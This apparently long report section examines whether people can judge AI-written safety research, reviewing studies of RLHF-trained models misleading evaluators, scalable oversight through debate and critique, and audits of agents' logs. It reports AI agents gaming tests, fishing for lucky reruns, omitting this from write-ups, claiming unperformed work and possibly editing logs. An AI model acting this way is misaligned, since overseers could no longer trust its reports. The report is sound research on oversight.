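Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

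Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators who had the passage were given three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from before or after the training. To measure false acceptance fairly, the researchers used only questions the model had got wrong both before and after the training.

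| Task | Rise in approval after training | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed after training. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs, so laziness was not the problem. On the reading task, the trained model was better than the untrained model at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tended to try. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% but often failed the evaluator's first test.

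Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

The experiment is limited as evidence about research. The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were not specialists and had only minutes, while the manager's reviewers may have days. The programming task also used a stand-in for human approval, rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. But the results show that an ordinary training method can produce the effect by accident.

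A rise of that size would make a reviewer's approval less useful to the manager. When the imaginary reviewer, who accepts 80% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones, approves a paper, its chance of being sound rises from 10% to 23%. If training increased her false acceptance rate by 18 percentage points, to 48%, as it did in programming, that chance would rise to only 16%.

Developers can avoid some of this by training on tasks that a computer can check, but a system can learn to exploit gaps in an automatic check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, though a researcher who doesn't yet know whether a monitor can work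 may set one unknowingly.

How far the fifth premise applies to a paper therefore depends on how the developer trained the system that wrote it. A reader who doesn't know the source can't take the training into account.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Developers can also train models directly to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy.

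In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had members of the public discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a person, without telling them which. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

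The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up".

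Knowing the source might not have helped them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Specialists judging a paper are in a better position than these listeners because they know the subject, can reread passages and look up claims, and are supposed to be looking for faults. The AI systems' average influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. But a company may act on a paper within days, and a forty-page paper can contain far more than 37 claims. The manager could ask for a list of the few claims the conclusion depends on and have her specialists spend their time on those.

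### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to a company that uses each generation of AI agents to study whether the next one is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it.

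The danger comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which people systematically misjudge. One is deciding what a safe measurement implies about a dangerous situation. A company can't release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so researchers measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and then judge how far the result applies to the dangerous situation. Whole fields can get such judgments wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, without good evidence.

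Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI systems may be harder to spot:

- Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model taking it.
- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
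- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between papers.
- Making a vastly more capable system safe may require arguments that people can't follow.

Training for approval has the most direct evidence, from the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The evidence for shared mistakes is indirect. AI judges from different companies miss many of the same errors, and agents built on a single model have even more in common. Unfamiliar mistakes may become less of a problem as reviewers gain experience. Experts who knew to look for copied methods in AI-generated proposals found many that earlier reviewers had missed.

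The company has some control over the problem of volume, since it could commission fewer papers or hire more reviewers. It could also have an agent pick out the most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it would then be relying on the agent's judgment of importance. Future systems are predicted to produce arguments beyond human understanding. Until then, a reviewer can refuse to approve what she can't follow, although she may reject some correct work.

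### Adding up ten papers

An assessment can go wrong even if every paper it relies on is correct about its own experiment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten may fail together.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being safe before anyone reads the papers, and each paper doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. Now suppose that after reading them, the company still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing about safety. The chance that the model is unsafe is then

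0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about fifty times higher, although no paper has changed. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, while an experiment that tested the theory might reduce it a great deal.

Reviewers who each see one paper can't detect this problem. Hiding the source makes it harder to detect, because even a reader who sees all ten papers won't know that the same model wrote them. The manager can keep her specialists blind to the source, but whoever combines their verdicts needs to know which papers share a model, a dataset or a method. Even then, some shared assumptions will be hard to find, because people in the same field often make them too.

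### Whether later work can correct the errors

Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this research. He points out that "normal science", such as biology and physics, is also full of fuzzy questions about what an experiment shows. Scientists have still made steady progress and reached broad agreement, because they can test rival interpretations with further experiments. He thinks much of the research on making AI safe is similar. Companies also have commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI research in fields such as medicine, and the same methods might work for safety. He is less hopeful about conceptual research.

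His view has a lot in its favour. A paper's first reviewers don't need to catch every error if other people will soon build on the result and find that it fails. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated attempts have corrected many errors of judgment, though more reliably in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

Later research is less likely to correct earlier errors if it has the same weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of agents that invent a new measure of safety. If the measure has a flaw that reviewers miss, every later project that tries to improve the score will inherit it. A hundred follow-up papers could then report progress without testing whether the measure tracks safety. Carlsmith's argument therefore holds only if some of the later work comes from people or systems that don't share the earlier work's assumptions, or from an experiment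 whose outcome doesn't depend on them.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not show what the drug does in a person. Griffin argues that research on making AI more capable has fairly direct and safe feedback, because poor ideas eventually lead to disappointing test scores or lost profit. For alignment, a direct test would be to release a superintelligence, but if it were misaligned, nobody could correct the design after the catastrophe.

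Medicine copes with this trade-off by moving in stages, from the laboratory to small trials and then larger ones. Griffin thinks the prospects for automating safety research depend on whether it has tasks with similarly safe and fairly direct feedback. The monitor paper suggests some safety research does. The manager could run the monitor alongside the slower human check for a month and compare what each catches. If the paper is wrong about the cheating the human check can find, she will learn this with little harm done, as Carlsmith would expect. She could repeat the comparison with the next model before relying on the monitor for that model.

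But the comparison won't reveal cheating that both checks miss. It also won't show whether the monitor can safely be the only safeguard on a model whose first undetected failure would do irreversible harm. Griffin's objection applies fully to the claim that it can, because the company would have to decide whether to believe that claim before the most direct test could take place. The manager could put off that decision by keeping the human check, for as long as people can still recognise the cheating they are looking for.

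## Whether debate, critique and other assistance repair the judgment

AI systems could help the manager's three specialists judge the monitor paper by listing its faults, arguing for and against its conclusion, or splitting it into questions small enough to check. The argument's sixth premise is that such help does not fully repair the judgment.

### Whether evaluating is easier than generating

Proposals for assisted judging assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which is often true. A cryptographer may need years to find an attack on a cipher that others can confirm quickly once she publishes it. Confirming that a cipher has no weakness is much harder, because somebody may still think of a new attack. Similarly, a specialist can usually confirm a fault that somebody points out in a research paper, but can't easily confirm that the paper has none.

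Jan Leike distinguishes a strong version of the claim from a weak one. The strong version is that people can tell all good proposals for aligning AI from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Leike thinks this is probably false, though he isn't sure it will fail for the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research. The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He is fairly optimistic that this would be enough to supervise even superhuman alignment research.

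Never accepting a bad proposal matters more than recognising every good one. Suppose again that 10% of the papers in a pool are sound. The imaginary lenient reviewer from earlier accepts 80% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones. A strict reviewer accepts 20% of sound papers and 1% of flawed ones.

| | Papers read | Sound papers accepted | Flawed papers accepted | Share of accepted papers that are sound |
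|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 100 | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| Strict reviewer | 100 | 2 | 0.9 | 69% |
| Strict reviewer | 400 | 8 | 3.6 | 69% |

The strict reviewer rejects most of the good work, but a company can make up for that by commissioning four times as many papers, if AI agents write them cheaply enough for it to afford them. Commissioning more papers would not help with the lenient reviewer, because the number of flawed papers accepted would grow in proportion. The two kinds of mistake also have different effects when a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

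Raising the bar for acceptance does not make every reviewer strict in this sense, because a reviewer who never notices a certain kind of error will still accept papers that contain it. Assistance is supposed to help reviewers catch those errors.

### Three ways to look for one hidden flaw

Suppose the monitor paper reports that the monitor caught 92 of 100 attempts at cheating, and the company will rely on any monitor that catches at least 90%. The agents tried 20 settings of the monitor on those same 100 attempts and reported only the best result. In reality, every setting catches 85% of attempts on average. A single setting would have about a 10% chance of catching 90 or more by luck, but the best of 20 would have about an 88% chance if the settings' results are independent. One sentence in an appendix mentions how the agents chose the setting, and none of the specialists has noticed it.

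With critique, a model lists the paper's faults and the specialists judge each one. A good critic would quote the sentence and explain that the agents should have tested the chosen setting on fresh attempts. A specialist can then check one sentence against a rule he already knows, instead of searching forty pages. If he is unsure, a second model can criticise the criticism, perhaps by arguing that the 20 settings were almost identical, so choosing among them made little difference. He then judges only that narrower point. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that further rounds may help because they shift a person's attention from details to general principles. People are also often better at comparing two things than at rating one.

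In a debate, one AI system argues that the monitor catches at least 90% of attempts, another argues that it doesn't, and each wins if the judge picks its side. The second system can win by pointing to the sentence in the appendix. The first may reply that the settings were almost identical, and the second may answer that scores across those settings ranged from 78 to 92. The judge can then ignore most of the paper and decide only whether that range matters. Debate works only if a true position is easier to defend than a false one. A debater may instead produce an obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

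Recursive decomposition splits the conclusion into smaller claims, and splits those again until a person or a program can check each one. A program could recount the 92 successes, a statistician could check the margin of error, and somebody else could check whether the agents chose the setting on separate attempts. The last check exposes the flaw, but if nobody thinks to include it, all the other checks pass and the conclusion is still wrong.

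All three methods also depend on the sentence in the appendix. If the agents had left it out, a critic might not have thought to ask how they chose the setting, as with some of the omissions in Litvak's test. A critic who did ask could not have found the answer in the text. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a human check is only as strong as the layer the person can observe.

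### Hiding the model's answer

Besides not knowing who produced the work, a debate judge should ideally not know which answer the model favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Confirmation bias*: automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to neglect evidence against it, and confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A judge who knows the model's answer, and knows that the model is usually right, is open to both.

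Hiding the answer is awkward with a research paper, because the abstract states it. The manager could withhold the paper's conclusions, give the data and methods to two debaters, and ask the judge a neutral question about how much cheating the monitor catches. Her specialists might still guess the conclusions, because they know the company would like to replace its slower human check. Recchia and colleagues worry about a similar case, where a person must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. The person may lean towards believing it before any debate begins, because the model is usually competent and the institution hopes for good news.

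### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people resist this pull. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess and then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from March 2023. The researchers told them the model was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation.

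| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants' first guesses | 55% |
| After questioning the model | 69% |
| After reading arguments for both answers and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model's own answers | 75% |

Talking to the model helped, but participants would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time. The difference between 69% and 73% could easily be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who hadn't. This kind of improvement matters most for oversight, though the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

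The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a newer model that makes consistent mistakes, or one that deceives competently.

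The second study gave people more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version, again right 75% of the time), and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

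Those with the list answered 73% correctly and those without it 74%. Ten other people, who used the web but saw no AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that seeing the model's answer may have lowered some people's scores.

Research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The effect also appeared among participants who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Similarly, a specialist who confirmed that the monitor paper's references exist and its percentages add up could become surer that the monitor works.

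### An earlier success, looked at again

These results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to an unreliable model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On exam-style factual questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered wrongly sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

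Longer conversations did not go with better answers, as they might have if careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues propose that people may have used a simpler strategy, answering when they knew and otherwise deferring to the model. Suppose the model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20, including five that the model gets wrong. Together they score 80, though the person has not found any errors by reasoning about the model's answers. This advantage shrinks as models make fewer mistakes on questions that people can already answer.

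The reanalysis shows that a team can beat its members without being good at oversight, but it doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The reanalysis also found no such pattern in the reading comprehension half of the 2022 experiment.

Both of Recchia's studies used models from 2023. Experts judged only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions likely to be helpful, and a current model would probably write better ones. It would also be right more often, so deferring to it would be more sensible on average, but its remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. Neither study used specialists judging work in their own field, who would have more knowledge to check the model's answer against.

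### Debates in front of human judges

Debate has done better in two more recent experiments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used disputed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, so the task was fairly close to research review. GPT-4o argued both sides with references, and the judges could ask questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts. Both teams compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, and that answer was wrong about half the time.

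| Topic and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63% | 70% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Scientific developments, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Scientific developments, single adviser | 51% | 49% |

Debate improved judgment in both cases and the adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's lead over the adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under 5 points and could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also found that judges who were more confident after a debate tended to be right more often. Of all the judges who had read a debate on the question, 61% were right, compared with 75% of the most confident 28%. A manager could accept a paper only when the judges are very sure, though a quarter of the confident verdicts in this study were wrong.

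Weighting several independent votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65%. Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate brought no further improvement, which fits the earlier finding that members of a grant panel reach agreement without their panel becoming more consistent with other panels.

However, a single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak comparison for debate, being much less useful than a model that gives its own best answer. When Recchia and colleagues published their studies, they knew of no public experiment in which assisted human judges had beaten judges who were simply told a leading model's preferred answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 picked the right statement 85% of the time before any debate, while human judges did so 58% of the time after one. Anyone willing to trust GPT-5.2 would have done better to ask it directly. Debate is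 meant for cases where that trust is in doubt, so this comparison doesn't show that debate is useless, but 58% accuracy on a two-choice question is much too low to be a safe basis for a decision.

Debaters can also win through rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side tried to sway the judge with an early framing of the case, a logical fallacy, jargon or sheer length. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (range about 3 to 14) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right, though no single device had a clear effect alone. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swung at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates probably contain less manipulation. But training debaters to win would also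 select for whatever sways judges.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

A specialist who sees an AI reviewer's verdict may defer to it, so showing only what the reviewer found may work better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People were shown different parts of an AI fact-checker's work and judged whether sentences written by a language model were accurate. The most informative results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and only about 60% accurate.

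People working alone judged 69% of these sentences correctly, compared with 73% for those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations. Adding its reasoning and verdict produced no clear gain over working alone, because people did better when the fact-checker was right and worse when it was wrong. A one-round debate neither helped nor hurt, and some people may have ignored it.

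The best procedure used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and gave the remaining sentences to people who saw its evidence. This was right 91% of the time on the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 88% for the fact-checker alone. It therefore beat simple deference to the model, which Recchia's participants could not do. But once the pool of participants had become more practised, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

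A model could show readers of the monitor paper the sentence from the appendix beside the standard rule about testing on fresh data, without saying whether to reject the paper. Choosing what to show still steers the reader. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study of paper review, which suggested that a detailed AI critique covers a lot of evidence but also influences which problems human supervisors attend to. If a critique of the monitor paper lists thirty faults but omits how the agents chose the setting, the specialists may be less likely to think of that than if they had seen no list.

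The manager's specialists could write their own reviews first. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial in which 50 students will submit a review they can't change, then either read AI feedback or spend the same time working alone. That comparison will separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second look. Recording a first opinion may not protect people much, since the freelancers in Recchia's second study also did so before they saw GPT-4's answer. But many of those freelancers had little to base an opinion on, and the specialists would have more.

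### Critics for AI judges

When the judge is also an AI model, a critic's effect depends on how good the critic is and how the judge treats it. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. They compared a judge that saw only the answering model's defence with one that also saw arguments from a critic that was free to agree with the answer or reject it. The critic clearly helped in three of five model pairings, reducing false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points while hardly increasing rejections of correct answers.

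The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If a critic cut the lenient reviewer's false acceptances from 30% to 20%, her approval would raise a paper's chance of being sound from 10% to 31%, instead of to 23%. That is a worthwhile gain from one critique, but most of the papers she accepted would still be flawed.

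A critic may be more useful during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were correct. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was rewarded for persuading it to reject answers. The model's accuracy peaked at 75% with the critic, 73% without it, and 77% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers.

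This is direct evidence that assistance can weaken selection pressure, at least in mathematics. In early trials, though, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues name open-ended research among the tasks that need such methods. A critic would need no more than 150 words to report the flaw in how the agents chose the monitor's setting, but might need more to explain why an experiment provides little evidence about a future model.

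### Questions with known answers

All these experiments used questions with known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges, so the results may not carry over to research tasks without clear answers. The judges in the debates also chose between two statements, one of them true. A paper, however, can be wrong in a way that neither debater mentions, and both debaters may share the same mistaken assumption. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they required long chains of reasoning.

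Defenders of assisted judging can reply that much of a research paper breaks down into parts with known standards. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, take this approach furthest. In their system, a language model proposes the assumptions behind a scientific argument, a person reviews them, and the formal proof checker Lean then verifies every step from the assumptions to the conclusion. They report that all the arguments in their examples could take this form.

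The method would probably expose the statistical flaw in the monitor paper. Going from "92 of 100" to "at least 90% in general" requires assuming that the agents did not choose the setting by its score on those 100 attempts. Once someone writes down that assumption as a separate line, a specialist would know to question it. The reply is therefore good for errors of this kind, and the results with programming and mathematics are probably a fair guide to them.

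Splitting up the work doesn't guarantee better judgment, however. Recchia and colleagues tried automating it by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet break legal, medical and Lojban questions into facts that a search engine could check, then combine the results. This did no better than direct questioning. A model newer than the 2024 one they used might succeed, but some of the difficulty lies in choosing the right parts and putting them back together.

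The monitor paper's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the 100 attempts at cheating resemble those a later model would make, and nobody can look up whether they do. Lean can show this dependence but not whether the assumption is true. A debate might still help, since one side would have a reason to describe forms of cheating that the specialists hadn't considered. But until the later model existed, nobody could tell whether the debate had led the specialists to the right verdict.

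The manager can at least measure how much assistance helps with the flaws she knows about. She could plant errors in AI-written papers, including settings chosen using the test data, then give half her specialists an AI critique and compare how many flawed papers each half accepts. She should also include unaltered papers that she has good reason to think are sound, to check whether the critique makes specialists reject more sound papers too.

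## Evidence beyond the text: logs, replication, proofs and questioning the author

So far the manager's three specialists have had only the text of the monitor paper. She could also give them the agents' code and logs, or have somebody rerun the experiments. She could score the monitor on cases the agents never saw, have a program check any mathematical proof, or question the agents.

### Judging a result and judging how it came about

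Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, you can check the equations, or you can find out how much the professors who wrote it know and how carefully they worked. Most real evaluations mix the two, and Carlsmith thinks the process matters more when the output is hard to check. He adds that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get.

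Carlsmith counts facts about the author as part of the process, such as how a developer trained the system and how it behaves in other tests. An overseer who hides the author gives up that evidence, but she can still share a project's logs, code and discarded runs without naming the author. For the monitor project, an assistant could remove the names of the model and its developer from the logs before a specialist opens them. The specialist would probably still guess that an AI system did the work, because the logs show a new experiment starting every four minutes through the night, and few people work that way. But he wouldn't know whose system it was, and he could still count the runs that the agents left out of the paper.

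### Logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs and code help. They first looked for four faults in two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. A system might choose easy test sets, let test data leak into training, report only flattering measures, or try many versions and publish whichever did best on the test. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, to make sure that neither system had seen it before.

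Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data. But both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or made-up set, and didn't always disclose this in the paper. Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist reported between 97% and 100%, which would have looked like an excellent result to a reader who didn't know about the wrong labels.

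To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the weakest training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist then picked that experiment for its paper 49% of the time, compared with 0% before the reversal.

They then asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

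| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects it flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects it wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |

With only the paper, the model's accuracy was about chance. Logs and code helped most with detecting leaked test data, where correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%, because that mistake is in the code. If only 10% of projects are free of a given fault, a project that receives a clean verdict has about a 10% chance of being free of it when the verdict is based on the paper alone, and a 26% chance when it is based on all the material.

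That is a modest gain, but the auditor was a small model from 2025, and newer checkers may do much better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on papers that evaluate public policies. On papers with a single error each, the best checkers found 99% of the errors in July 2026, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold within a year. These figures cover only the types of error in the researchers' own catalogue, and a checker can't find a discarded run that isn't in the material it is given.

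The logs may also be false. Two of the faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. To plant a data leak, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. An agent with access to its own logs could edit them to conceal a leak. The manager therefore needs logs that the company's computers record automatically and store where the agents can't change them.

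### What the write-ups left out

The research group Epoch AI found an example of something only logs could reveal, in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

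Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing, and only for some measures, while Sol didn't mention them at all. Both models also described their mechanisms at length, though these had little effect.

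Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A specialist could have checked every sentence for accuracy and still approved both. The transcripts contained the runs that would have changed the specialist's mind.

Other agents' papers plainly do not match the records of their work. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, producing 135 papers. An AI judge compared these papers with the agents' code and logs, and 114 failed its integrity check, usually because the agent had claimed work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

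The figure of 114 depends heavily on the judge and the rules. A paper failed if it broke a single condition. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which had also written 15 of the papers and passed 11 of its own, more than it passed for any other agent. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, gave 30 of the papers to a judge from another company. This second judge ranked the developers' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking therefore looks more dependable than the failure rate, though 30 papers are not enough to be sure of either.

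Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers that lacked support were somewhere in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one in the paper. The agent had misattributed these numbers, not invented them. An automated check that only searches the files for a matching number would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

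The researchers wrote a program that uses the words around a number to work out which run it should have come from. It certified about a quarter of the numbers, and human annotators agreed with 92% of its certificates. Most of the numbers it couldn't certify were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason for a person to check the number but isn't evidence that the claim is false.

### The cost and limits of an audit

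Auditing takes much less time than the research. The agents in the study by Lee and colleagues took 1,943 hours to produce their papers, and the judge took 63 hours to assess them, or about 28 minutes per paper. It is harder to make sure that an AI auditor has done its job. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some of the files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. When an agent left files unopened without telling the user, it missed planted defects almost twice as often as when it opened every file. The auditor also leaves a log, so the manager can use a simple program to list the files the auditor opened.

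*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that researchers publish a package instead of a paper. The package would link every claim to raw output and keep the failed attempts, which could make auditing easier. Programs would do the objective checks, leaving people free to judge significance, novelty and taste. In tests, the record of failures helped later agents make faster progress, but it could also stop a capable agent from trying anything very different.

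Even complete and accurate logs can describe a poor experiment. Zhang and colleagues inspected their 117 agent-written papers and judged that about half had too little evidence, for example because the agent had used one small dataset or run a random procedure once. Checking the logs of such a project would confirm that the agent did what it reported.

### Running the experiments again

In the earlier example, the agents reported that the monitor caught 92 of 100 attempts, but this was the best result among 20 settings, each with a true catch rate of 85%. If an engineer reruns their code on the same 100 attempts, she will get 92 again, which would show that the agents didn't invent the number but wouldn't rule out luck.

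She needs new attempts. With 400 of them, a monitor that really catches 85% has about a 0.2% chance of reaching 90%, while one that really catches 92% has about a 94% chance. Passing this test would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the better monitor by several hundred, compared with about 3 for a typical reviewer's approval in the earlier examples. The engineer doesn't need to know who built the monitor or be an expert on it.

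Some experiments produce different results each time they are run, even on the same data, because training a model involves chance. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, just as averaging independent reviews does.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about how fast AI-written programs can train an image classifier, bases its scores on 200 runs of each program. The average of 200 runs is about 14 times as precise as a single run, because precision grows with the square root of the number of runs. Repeating a run this many times is practical when each run is very short. When an experiment occupies many GPUs for a week, even a second run may cost more than the specialists' time.

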